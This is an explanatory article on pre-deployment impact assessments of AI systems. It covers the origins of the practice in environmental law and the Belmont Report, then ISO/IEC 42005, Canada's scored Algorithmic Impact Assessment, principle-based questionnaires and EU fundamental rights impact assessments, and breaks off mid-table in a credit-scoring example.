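# Pre-deployment impact assessment of AI systems and the measurability of ethical principles

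## Impact assessment, and the principles of respect, beneficence and justice

An impact assessment of an AI system is a documented process for working out how the system may affect people, society and the environment. An organisation does it before putting the system to use and updates it later. The organisation may be the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it on people. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the developer is the software firm that sells it and the deployer is the employer that uses it. Managers use the written result to decide whether to go ahead and what to fix first. Regulators can use it to check that decision, and if the organisation publishes it, applicants and their advocates can use it to object.

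*What Is Impact Assessment?* (2009), by the field's professional body, the International Association for Impact Assessment, defines an impact as the difference between what happens if someone takes an action and what happens if nobody does. Assessors must forecast both outcomes before a system is used, and afterwards they can observe only the outcome of using it. For the ranking tool, the right comparison is with how the employer would otherwise have hired, perhaps through hurried recruiters with prejudices of their own, so the tool's error rate alone is not enough to determine its impact.

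The explainer *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, distinguishes impact assessment from risk assessment and auditing. A risk assessment covers only what might go wrong, while in an audit an outside party examines the system. The think tank also expects effort to match the stakes, with less scrutiny for film recommendations than for decisions on hiring or loans. Guidance from ISO (2025), the international standards body, applies to organisations of any size and covers the whole life of a system, from design to monitoring after release.

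An impact assessment has to do more than test for errors. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessment by the New York research institute Data & Society, describes a "specification dilemma", in which a system can do harm either by failing to work as specified or by working exactly as specified. Facial recognition fails to work as specified when a false match leads police to arrest the wrong person. But it also does harm when it accurately identifies people at a protest and others stay away for fear of it, and no measure of accuracy would detect that harm.

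### From environmental statements to algorithms

The form comes from environmental law. The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and it took effect on 1 January 1970. ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, identifies it as the first federal statute to use the "impact statement" approach. In U.S. Congress' *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, as amended* (1970), the core duty falls on federal agencies, which must attach a "detailed statement" to any major proposal that significantly affects the environment. The responsible official has to set out:

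- the environmental impact of the proposal;
- the adverse effects that nobody could avoid if it went ahead;
- the alternatives;
- the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any irreversible commitment of resources.

The official must also consult other agencies with relevant expertise and make the statement public. In the preceding clause, Congress told agencies to develop methods for giving "presently unquantified environmental amenities and values" appropriate consideration alongside economic and technical factors. Congress thus recognized from the start that some important values had not been quantified, and it asked agencies to weigh them without requiring that they be quantified.

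These clauses oblige an agency to write a statement, but not to choose the least damaging option. Clarke (2009), in a history of privacy impact assessment, describes how people affected by large projects grew cynical, because an agency could gloss over problems in a statement or give them little weight. The remedy was to make the statement the final product of a wider process, with publication beforehand, public consultation, a further round of publication and then review.

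Privacy assessment grew partly from this practice and partly from "technology assessment", which an office of the US Congress carried out from 1972 to 1995. In 1977 a federal study commission complained that US privacy law provided no way to answer the question "Should a particular record-keeping policy, practice, or system exist at all?" Privacy impact assessment matured as a method between 1995 and 2005, and Clarke offers two possible explanations for its rise. Large organisations may have been giving up some of their power over citizens and customers, or they may have learned that people resist intrusive systems and begun managing that risk like any other. Both explanations also fit AI assessments, and the assessment documents alone will rarely show which is right.

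Human rights impact assessments came next. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, cites the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights for a description of them. Companies including Facebook and Google later commissioned such assessments of their own platforms and products, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a framework for public agencies that use automated decision systems and compared it directly with the environmental impact statement. In 2019, members of the US Congress proposed a bill that would have required assessments from companies with many users.

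*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that how an impact assessment regime structures accountability matters more than the list of topics in the report. Its main example is environmental justice, the concern that pollution falls hardest on poor and minority communities. When environmental assessments left this out, communities used their procedural rights to challenge them as incomplete. Officials then studied the harms and added them to later assessments. On this view, a good template for AI impact assessments is worth little unless someone outside the organisation has standing to challenge the answers as inadequate.

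### The Belmont Report

The principles of respect, beneficence and justice originated separately, in medical research. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers followed poor, rural Black men with the disease and withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available. Congress responded to such abuses in July 1974 by creating a national commission to identify principles for research on human subjects. Its eleven members, who included physicians, lawyers and ethicists, met monthly for nearly four years. They published the Belmont Report in April 1979, naming it after the conference center where they had held four days of discussions in 1976. The US health department keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

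The commission defined respect for persons as two requirements: to acknowledge people's autonomy, and to protect those whose autonomy is diminished, such as young children or people with severe illness. These can conflict, as with prisoners. The first seems to require that they be free to volunteer for a study, but prison conditions may pressure them into volunteering, in which case the second requires that they be protected. Researchers apply the principle through informed consent, which requires them to give subjects enough information, make sure that they understand it, and leave them free of coercion and undue influence. Understanding is partly testable, and the commission suggested oral or written tests of comprehension on some occasions. Freedom from undue influence is harder to test, and the commission thought it impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends.

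The commission put two rules under beneficence, to do no harm and to maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. It treated both as obligations, though everyday speech might call them kindness. Reviewers apply the principle by assessing risks and benefits. They consider psychological, physical, legal, social and economic harms, and assess the likelihood and severity of each separately, because a phrase like "small risk" doesn't distinguish between the two.

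Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. The commission listed five accepted formulas for a just distribution: an equal share for each person, or a share according to need, effort, contribution to society, or merit. It did not choose among them. In practice, justice requires the fair selection of subjects at two levels. A researcher must not reserve promising treatments for favoured patients. Research as a whole should not keep drawing on welfare patients or ethnic minorities because they are easy to recruit, which can happen even when every researcher selects fairly.

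The commission called its principles "general prescriptive judgments" and meant them to help scientists, research subjects, reviewers and interested citizens understand the ethical issues in research on people. The principles do not yield a score; a review committee, known in the US as an institutional review board, judges whether a study's risks are justified. The commission observed that talk of "balancing" risks against benefits is metaphorical, and that "only on rare occasions will quantitative techniques be available". It still wanted reviewers to reason systematically by checking an investigator's estimates against known facts and other studies, considering alternatives, and making explicit how they arrived at the risks. It also ruled out brutal or inhumane treatment whatever the benefit, which simply subtracting harms from benefits would not do.

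### How the principles reached AI

Computer security researchers took up the Belmont principles first. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, applied all three to research on information and communication technology and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also suggested that researchers evaluate their own projects with an "Ethical Impact Assessment", which combined the Belmont principles with the tradition of environmental impact assessment.

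A second route ran through medical ethics. In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp, who had worked on the Belmont Report, and James Childress published a textbook with four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In 2018 Floridi and colleagues reduced 47 principles from six sets of AI guidelines to those four plus "explicability", according to a table in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025). *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) prefers the older "respect for persons" to "respect for autonomy" because the older term includes communal ties and covers people with a reduced capacity to reason.

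The most direct application of these principles came in February 2024 from Greene, Theofanos and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Their paper grew out of discussions in 2022 between the laboratory's computing staff and its research protections office, whose director, Andrews, was a co-author (Andrews, 2024, in *NIST Human Research Protections Program*). As NIST summarises the proposal, respect would require people's informed consent for what happens to them and their data, so scraping personal data from the web without consent would breach it. Beneficence would mean designing studies to minimise risk to participants, and justice would mean selecting subjects fairly. The Belmont commission worried mostly about researchers wrongly including vulnerable people, but the NIST researchers worry as much about wrongful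 exclusion, because a face recognition system trained mainly on one demographic group performs worse on others.

The paper is not official guidance. US rules based on the Belmont Report are binding for government research but voluntary for industry, and Greene has said that the team wants thoughtfulness, not more regulation. The proposal is also narrower than an impact assessment, since it protects people who take part in AI research or whose data developers use for training. A job applicant whom an employer rejects based on a finished product's output is usually in neither group. Applying the principles to deployed systems is therefore an analogy. It is weakest for consent, because nobody asked the applicant for it and refusing might have meant giving up the job.

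Gray (2024), in *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, makes the related objection that the Belmont principles, though a good starting point, are too individualistic because they govern dealings between a researcher and a participant. An AI model produces inferences about whole groups, including people who contributed nothing to it. Researchers could follow the principles exactly and still neglect the interests of those groups, so Gray would have the affected communities help decide what counts as a risk or a benefit.

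Later lists of AI principles are much longer. The broadest set in *Concepts of Ethics and Their Application to AI*, taken from Jobin and colleagues' review of published guidelines, has eleven entries, including transparency, privacy, trust, sustainability and solidarity. Canca (2020), in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, divides such lists into core and instrumental principles. Core principles cover things that are valuable for their own sake, and Canca counts three: respect for autonomy, beneficence (including the avoidance of harm) and justice. Instrumental principles, such as transparency, privacy, consent and accountability, are valuable because they protect the core ones.

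In practice, instrumental principles can substitute for one another. A judge and a defendant need an explanation of a risk score that affects bail, but a driver does not need one from fuel-saving software, where rigorous safety testing does more good. Core principles cannot be substituted in this way. Canca imagines developers who need personal data quickly to build a diagnostic system for a dangerous, contagious disease. People would die while the developers waited for consent, but using the data without consent would violate autonomy, and a checklist cannot resolve that conflict.

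Canca's team sorted all the published AI principles it had collected by October 2020 into three core categories. About 25–30% concerned autonomy, 32–36% harm and benefit, and 36–42% justice. The even spread is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the team assigned every principle to one of the three, and Canca concedes that the justice category is very broad. Some would also dispute the sorting, since many lawyers treat privacy as a right in itself, and sustainability concerns people not yet born, who can neither consent nor be selected as subjects. Still, the distinction between means and ends is useful for measurement. Counting how many decisions come with an explanation measures a means, but doesn't show whether those explanations leave anyone better able to run their own life.

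### The vocabulary of measurement

A few terms from measurement theory make that point more exact. Suppose a city wants to know how safe its restaurants' food is. Safety is the construct, which the city wants to measure but cannot observe directly. The city operationalises safety by specifying the observations and rules for measuring it. Inspectors check fridge temperatures, look for signs of pests and deduct points from 100. The resulting score is the indicator, an observable quantity or rating used as a sign of the construct. If the city closes any kitchen that scores below 70, 70 is the threshold. Someone has to choose that number, and the choice depends on how much illness the city will tolerate as well as on how well the score indicates safety.

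Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree. If two inspectors visit a restaurant on the same afternoon, scores of 91 and 90 suggest that the measure is reliable, while scores of 91 and 62 do not. Validity is the degree to which an indicator captures its construct. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, an owner who cleans the kitchen only on inspection days can earn 91 from every inspector while diners still fall ill. Letter grades form an ordinal scale, which ranks results without measuring the distances between them. An A is better than a B, but the gap between A and B may not equal the gap between B and C, so an average of the grades has no clear meaning. The same is true of "low", "medium" and "high" risk ratings.

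Data & Society makes a similar distinction for algorithms. Its researchers call impacts "evaluative constructs", meaning that people have to define them, and in a way that allows measurement. In their example, a hiring algorithm has different error rates for men and women. That difference is the impact, and unfair exclusion from the job is the harm. In the terms used here, the error rates are an indicator and the unfairness is the construct. The researchers advise assessors to identify the harm before deciding how to measure it.

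Two questions about AI impact assessments therefore need separate answers: whether they foresee impacts and lead anyone to change or abandon a system, and whether their indicators measure the principles they name. Inspections might make kitchens cleaner even with a crude score, because owners expect a visit, and a laboratory might devise an excellent test for bacteria that no city ever acts on. Answering the first question requires comparing forecasts with what later happened and looking for decisions that changed because of an assessment. Answering the second requires checking an indicator against other evidence of the same construct, such as whether people who "consented" can say what they agreed to.

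## Process standards and scored questionnaires

An organisation can base an impact assessment on a standard that describes the steps to follow, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025. Alternatively, it can use a questionnaire that converts answers into a score, such as Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which federal departments must complete for automated decision systems. An organisation that applies the standard makes most of the judgements itself, whereas many of those in the questionnaire were made in advance, when each answer was assigned a number of points.

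### The steps of ISO/IEC 42005

ISO develops its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) has two main parts, one on running an assessment process and one on what to document. In the final draft, from January 2025, an organisation using the standard first decides when to assess its AI systems, how often to update the results, and whether every system needs an assessment. It may use triage, in which staff do a shorter assessment to find out whether a system is "high-risk" and needs a full one. An organisation that uses triage should write down what it means by "high-risk".

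The organisation should also consider a new assessment when any of these change:

- the intended use of the system, or its users;
- customers' expectations;
- the system itself, including its data, type, complexity or performance;
- the environment in which it operates;
- the wider context, such as the law, contracts, internal policies, the people affected, or the places and sectors where the organisation works.

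The reassessment should come before the change takes effect. Suppose an employer bought a tool to rank applicants for warehouse jobs and now wants to use it for management jobs. The software is the same, but the use and the people affected are different, so the employer should reassess before anyone applies for a management job.

The organisation next sets the assessment's scope and assigns responsibilities. An assessment can cover a whole system or a single component, and it can describe the organisation's own role, for example as the provider of the data or of the model. If several AI systems are interconnected, the organisation should consider assessing them together. In hiring, one product might read CVs and another might score video interviews, and each could look harmless on its own but cause harm when an applicant has to pass both. The organisation also decides who will find the resources,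 report the results, set up the approval process and talk to interested parties, including labour representatives. These people need relevant experience and access to the necessary information, which may be difficult for a deployer to get because it often knows only what the vendor will disclose.

The organisation then sets thresholds. ISO/IEC define a sensitive use as one that "can have a significant adverse impact" on individuals, groups or societies, and a restricted use as one that laws, company policies or contracts constrain. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the published ISO standard, thresholds should reflect legal requirements, ethical frameworks, the state of the art and the expectations of interested parties. The organisation should also document what happens when a use crosses a threshold, such as referral to senior managers or an additional review.

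The assessors evaluate each impact only after these preparations. They estimate its size and likelihood, and record how different objectives interact. For example, deleting applicants' ethnicity from the data may protect their privacy, but it makes unequal error rates harder to detect. Once the assessors have analysed and recorded the results, someone has to approve them. The approval procedure should specify who signs and when the organisation needs outside validation. Monitoring and periodic review follow.

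The contents list of ISO/IEC's published edition shows what the record should contain. The right-hand column below applies each item to the hiring tool.

| What to document | A possible entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| System: capabilities, purpose, intended and unintended uses | Ranks applicants for interview; not designed to choose whom to dismiss |
| Data and its quality | Ten years of hiring records, with few applicants over 55 |
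| Algorithms and models | A ranking model that the vendor trained and the employer adjusted |
| Deployment setting: places, languages, constraints | Two countries, with CVs in French and English |
| Interested parties, directly affected or otherwise | Applicants; recruiters and trade unions |
| Benefits and harms | Faster replies; unfair exclusion of older applicants |
| Failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse | An outage on the closing date; recruiters who never open low-ranked CVs |
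| Measures to address harms and benefits | A recruiter reads a random sample of low-ranked CVs |

The draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" narrowly, as uses that the developer did not intend but that could result from the predictable behaviour of intended users. The recruiter who treats a ranking as final fits this definition. An outsider who plants hidden text in a CV to raise its rank does not obviously fit it, so an employer would have to consider that risk elsewhere in the assessment.

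The standard is guidance, and the draft uses "should" throughout, which marks a recommendation in ISO's drafting language. CMS often writes "must" in its summary, but also notes that the standard does not require certification. Because each organisation chooses its own thresholds, the standard does not set, for instance, how large a difference in error rates is unacceptable. Two employers could follow every step and reach different conclusions about whether applicant ranking is a sensitive use.

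There is a reason for this restraint. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024) find no consensus on what makes an assessment "high-quality", and they expect developers without adequate norms to put their own interests first. They think a template for the process could limit developers' discretion. People can agree that an employer should consult applicants and record who approved the tool, even if they disagree about how much unfairness is too much. But Skoric and colleagues say a methodology also needs indicators, rating scales and guidance on trade-offs, and an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42005 still has to find most of these for itself.

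### How Canada's questionnaire produces a score

The Canadian government supplies both the rating scale and the thresholds. The official guide to the questionnaire is the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, then publishes the second result. The questionnaire is short for an impact assessment. The online form, Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, listed a completion time of 35 minutes or more for an earlier version with about 80 questions, though gathering the information takes longer.

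The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures that a department takes to manage the risk. Each answer to a scored question has a fixed number of points. The Government of Canada publishes the tool's code, in which the weight forms part of the answer's label, so that "item1-3" denotes the first answer to a question and adds three points. The risk questions fall into six areas:

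| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |

Mitigation has a separate maximum of 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for other measures, such as audit trails, data quality checks and a way for people to challenge decisions. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise the raw score is unchanged. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and 76% or more is Level IV (very high).

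A system with a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum, is at Level III. The department needs 62 mitigation points (80% of 77 is 61.6) to reduce the score to 76.5, or 45%, and move the system down to Level II. If it has only 61, the score isn't reduced and the system stays at Level III.

Under this rule, mitigation points change the score only when the total reaches 62. A total of 10 has the same effect as a total of 61, and points beyond 62 add nothing. A department can also reach 62 without consulting anyone, because the other measures are worth up to 67. The rule does limit how far mitigation can offset risk. The deduction can never lower a system by more than one level, and a system with the maximum raw score would still be at 85%, well inside Level IV.

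On the risk side, the impact area is worth slightly less than the data area, even though it covers effects on rights, equality, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. A system that scored the maximum for impact and for the type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and the tool would describe its impact as "moderate".

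### What the levels require

Some duties under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making apply at every level. Departments must consult their lawyers, test and monitor outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Other requirements, including peer review and human involvement, increase with the level. Level I adds few duties. The department must publish a plain-language explanation of common results, but it needs no peer review or special approval, and the system may make decisions without direct human involvement.

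The original 2019 directive required expert peer review and a public notice from Level II upward. At Levels III and IV, a person had to make the final decision. A Level III system also needed approval from the department's deputy head. A Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, but the directive did not prohibit any system because of its score.

In the example above, the sixty-second mitigation point could have removed the duty to have a person make the final decision, even if the department earned it for something unrelated, such as a better log of software changes. But once the tool has assigned a level, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat specifies that carrying out the measures required at that level does not lower it, and that the level can change only if the department completes a new assessment.

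### A completed questionnaire

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the points add up. The department, which runs employment insurance, had a backlog of claims to recalculate after new information came in. It trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the person's benefit. Officers could then close the "no change" cases and concentrate on the rest. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the system had a raw score of 30 and 29 mitigation points, which match the sums of the points for the individual answers. The final score was also 30, as the rule implies for a department that falls short of the 80% mark, and this put the system at Level I.

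Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 risk points. Using several data sources and connecting to other IT systems added four points each. Five questions covered effects on rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health; economic interests; and the environment. The department answered "little to no impact" to all five, which added one point each.

The questionnaire relies on the department's own view of what counts as little economic impact. The department reported that the model identified "no change" claims correctly 90% of the time, and described the worst case as a person entitled to a higher benefit whose claim the model marked "no change". Random spot checks might find some of these people, and anyone who asked about their file would get a recalculation. Still, a small underpayment can matter a great deal to someone out of work. The department also answered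 that its clients were not "particularly vulnerable".

One question combined equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, which belong partly to respect and partly to justice. A system that treated every group alike but exposed everyone's private records would get a single rating covering both. Respondents are asked to explain their ratings, but the explanation carries no points. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to justify its low ratings for rights and for this combined item. That paragraph explains why the department wanted the system, but not why people's dignity would be safe.

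The department also answered that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points, and later that it used information in a closed system with no connection to any other, which added a mitigation point. Both answers may have been right in some technical sense, but the tool only added up the points, so a human reviewer would have had to ask about the apparent contradiction. The discrepancy did not affect this system's level.

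### Unknown answers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that do not know an answer to "select the lowest score option for the question". For mitigation questions this is cautious, since a department that isn't sure whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. For risk questions it has the opposite effect, because the lowest-scoring option indicates the least risk. A team that has never checked whether its model uses personal information gets the same score as a team that has checked and found none.

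A few unknowns can change a system's level. If the team didn't know that the 90-point system draws on several data sources and connects to other IT systems, its score would fall to 82, or 49%, because those answers were worth four points each in the employment insurance assessment. This would put the system at Level II without any mitigation.

The instruction is hard to defend just before the system starts making decisions about people, though it is easier to defend at the start of a project, when many details are undecided and the second assessment is still to come. Scoring unknown risks at the maximum would overstate the level of some early projects, but it would give teams a reason to investigate those risks. A separate "don't know" option would at least let readers distinguish unknown risks from those found to be low.

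### Where the weights came from

The weights came from officials' judgement and from consultation. Corriveau, who was advising the Treasury Board Secretariat on AI, described the design in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2018). Corriveau called scoring "our greatest challenge" and reported that the team had developed two scoring systems, neither optimal. The paper proposed workshops at a major machine learning conference, where researchers could suggest alternatives and try the tool on example cases. Each answer then affected five separate scores, including ones for social and economic impact and for procedural fairness, whereas the present tool combines everything into one total.

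*Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (Rodo, 2019), published on the project's wiki in March 2019, announced six weeks of consultation with departments on the questions, answers and scoring, with a new version of the form each week. The consultation was to start on 29 March, so most of it would fall after the directive took effect in April. The departments helping to set the weights would also be bound by the resulting levels. They knew their own programmes well but had an interest in low scores.

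Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed two of the officials responsible for the tool. They set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others, and they have adjusted the scoring as they added questions. The form has grown considerably from an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation. Each added question can change the maximum score and the relative weight of the other questions, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable.

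Neither Corriveau nor Kaye describes a study that compared scores with what happened to people afterwards. Such a study might test whether Level III systems lead to more successful appeals than Level I systems, or whether the data questions predict harm better than the impact questions do. Without that evidence, a score of 53% summarises official judgements about importance and can't be read as a measurement of harm. It also adds up ordinal ratings as if the steps between them had a known size.

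The score may still be adequate for its main purpose, deciding how much scrutiny a project gets. A rough ranking can do that if dangerous systems seldom end up at the bottom. Outsiders can also recalculate a score and dispute particular answers, because the government publishes the weights and departments publish their answers. The quality of the ranking depends on who fills in the form. One of the officials told Kaye that IT departments often completed the early assessments, and that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to do so.

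### Questionnaires organised by principle

Other designers have arranged their questions around ethical principles. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) presents four questionnaires for use in Brazil, all drawing on existing Brazilian law. They cover privacy and data protection, children and adolescents, discrimination, and consumer rights, and a preliminary survey determines which of them a system needs. Each question bears on at least three principles. An answer can raise the impact score for a principle by up to 1 point or, if the developer has taken mitigating measures, lower it by up to 1. Opportunities to lower the score make up only about a fifth of the total, because the designers mainly wanted to detect failures to comply.

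The developer also completes a survey with open-ended questions about the system's purpose and users. An outside ethics board reads all the answers and rates the system's impact as low, intermediate or high for each of six principles: fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability, truthfulness and sustainability. The scores do not determine these ratings. Because the board rates each principle separately, a low rating for sustainability does not offset a high one for fairness. Each rating leads to recommendations that explain why the principle matters, what the developer should do and how to do it. The list omits autonomy and overall benefit to people, so the assessment covers respect and beneficence only indirectly.

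Corrêa and colleagues question whether anyone can translate legal standards into a cardinal scale, on which the distances between numbers have meaning. They also call the board's human judgement a weak spot in their own method because its members may be biased. The board can correct a misleading score, but it also adds a source of disagreement. The researchers had not fully implemented or tested the design when they published it, so there was no evidence on whether two boards would give the same system the same ratings.

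Lee, Perera and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, aimed for wider coverage in *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024). They collected 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including Canada's AIA, and merged similar ones. After trials with AI projects and a review of the EU AI Act and another ISO standard, they had 245 questions under eight principles. The questions have three levels of detail. An executive might answer a general question, such as "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?", while a developer would answer a more detailed one about whether the team tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. The combined answers to the detailed questions provide what Lee and colleagues call a "crude metric" for the general ones.

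Most of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and Lee and colleagues warn that this can encourage a checkbox mentality unless assessors demand evidence and judge its quality. In their first trial, with eight AI projects, they chose three to five questions per principle and put them to the teams in 90-minute interviews, where they could ask for the details behind a "yes".

The number of questions also varies between principles. Accountability has 57 and privacy and security have 47, but contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision, has only four. If an organisation used the share of "yes" answers as its score, one answer would change the contestability score by 25 percentage points and the accountability score by less than two. The counts partly reflect what the earlier source frameworks covered, and only two of them contributed questions on contestability. Many of the questions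 concern what the developer does. One is "Do you establish mechanisms that facilitate the system's auditability?", and a team could truthfully answer yes before anyone had audited the system.

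## Assessments of the effect on rights, and the laws that require them

Assessors can also start from people's existing legal rights instead of ethical principles. The rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights include dignity, privacy, non-discrimination, health care and a fair trial. For each right, assessors work out whether the system could interfere with it, whom that would affect and how badly. These rights overlap with the principles of respect and justice but only partly cover beneficence, because a system can do people a lot of good without affecting any right.

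Courts have spent decades deciding what these rights mean, so assessors don't have to invent their own definition of discrimination. Under the Charter's test for weighing a right against other aims, any limit on the right must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A benefit to the average customer therefore does not by itself justify serious harm to a few.

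### Which deployers Article 27 covers

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers of "high-risk" systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using them. The duty applies to systems used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including some in employment, education, policing and migration. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, identifies these deployers as public bodies, private organisations that deliver public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or insurance. The insurance category covers only life and health insurance, and the credit category excludes fraud detection. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply, are exempt even if a public body uses them.

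Under the EU AI Act, a city council that ranked job applicants by software would have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A private employer using the same software would not, unless it provided a public service, although the Act classes the software as high-risk in both cases. The same error could deny an applicant a job at either place, so the duty depends more on the type of organisation than on the seriousness of the harm.

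A covered deployer has to set out:

- the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider (roughly, the developer) has disclosed;
- how it will arrange human oversight, following the provider's instructions;
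- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

Article 27 does not specify how to rate a risk or how much risk is too much. It also does not require the deployer to discuss alternatives, whereas US agencies have had to do so in environmental statements since 1970. The first item on the list is worded on the assumption that the deployer will use the system.

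The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and submits a completed template with the results. Article 27 does not require it to wait for permission. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing assessment, but it must update the information if it considers that something on the list has changed. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, with exceptions in areas such as policing and migration. Banks and insurers do not have to do this, so a rejected borrower may never find out what the bank's assessment contained.

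### The draft template and the new start date

The European Commission published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. According to its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template consists of questions that follow the order of the list in Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when to do it, and how the deployer's duties relate to the provider's.

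The AI Office also invited deployers to apply by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans an online version that they can fill in.

The duty to assess begins on 2 December 2027. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it along with most other rules on high-risk systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

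A Council of the EU text attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervision and product checks. It concludes that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in 2025, it also cited a lack of guidance and compliance tools.

The missing standards were mainly for providers. But deployers depend on providers for information about a system's accuracy and limits, and the Commission had not published even a draft of the template for deployers by the original date. Under the old timetable, banks and councils would have had to write their own templates. The drawback of the delay is that they have another 16 months in which they can start using high-risk systems without a FRIA.

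FRA, the EU rights agency, interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. They may need more help than a template can give, because someone can write something under every heading of a form without knowing how to judge a risk. FRA also wants assessments to look beyond privacy and non-discrimination.

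### Mantelero's four ratings

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed a method for making these judgements. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) analyses the new duty and proposes the main elements of a template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the method for scientists seeking EU research funding. The Commission's research directorate issued it in May 2026 as an ethics advice note. The note is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations. However, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the note's checklist, ethics reviewers should request an assessment if a proposal lacks one.

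The work begins with planning and scoping, in which the team describes the system, identifies the people it could affect, and decides which rights are at stake. An annex to the note gives examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the Charter. One system often affects several rights. For instance, a companion robot for schoolchildren may convey values in conversation, which bears on the right to education, the rights of the child and freedom of thought.

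The team then takes one right at a time and makes four ratings, each of them low, medium, high or very high:

- the probability that harm will occur;
- exposure, or how many people it could reach;
- the gravity of the harm;
- the effort needed to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

The team then combines the ratings in pairs. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers that uses the same approach, lists the tables for doing this. Probability and exposure give the likelihood of harm, and gravity and effort give its severity. A last table combines likelihood and severity into an overall risk level for that right. The team then chooses measures to reduce the risk and rates the right again to find the residual risk.

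The assessment ends with a list of rights, each with its own risk level. Mantelero's note does not convert these levels into numbers or average them. An average would make a system look fairly safe even if it posed a very high risk to one right and low risks to five others. The single total in Canada's questionnaire can hide a high risk in the same way.

### Non-discrimination in a credit-scoring system

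Suppose a bank wants to use a model that scores loan applicants, and its assessment team has reached the right to non-discrimination. The bank trained the model on past borrowers, few of whom were recent immigrants. Many recent immigrants have short credit histories in their new country, and the model tends to give such people low scores even if they would repay. That could amount to indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. In this invented case, the team's ratings might look like this:

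| Rating | Reasoning before any measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | In tests on past loans, the model often underrated people with short histories who did repay | High | Medium |
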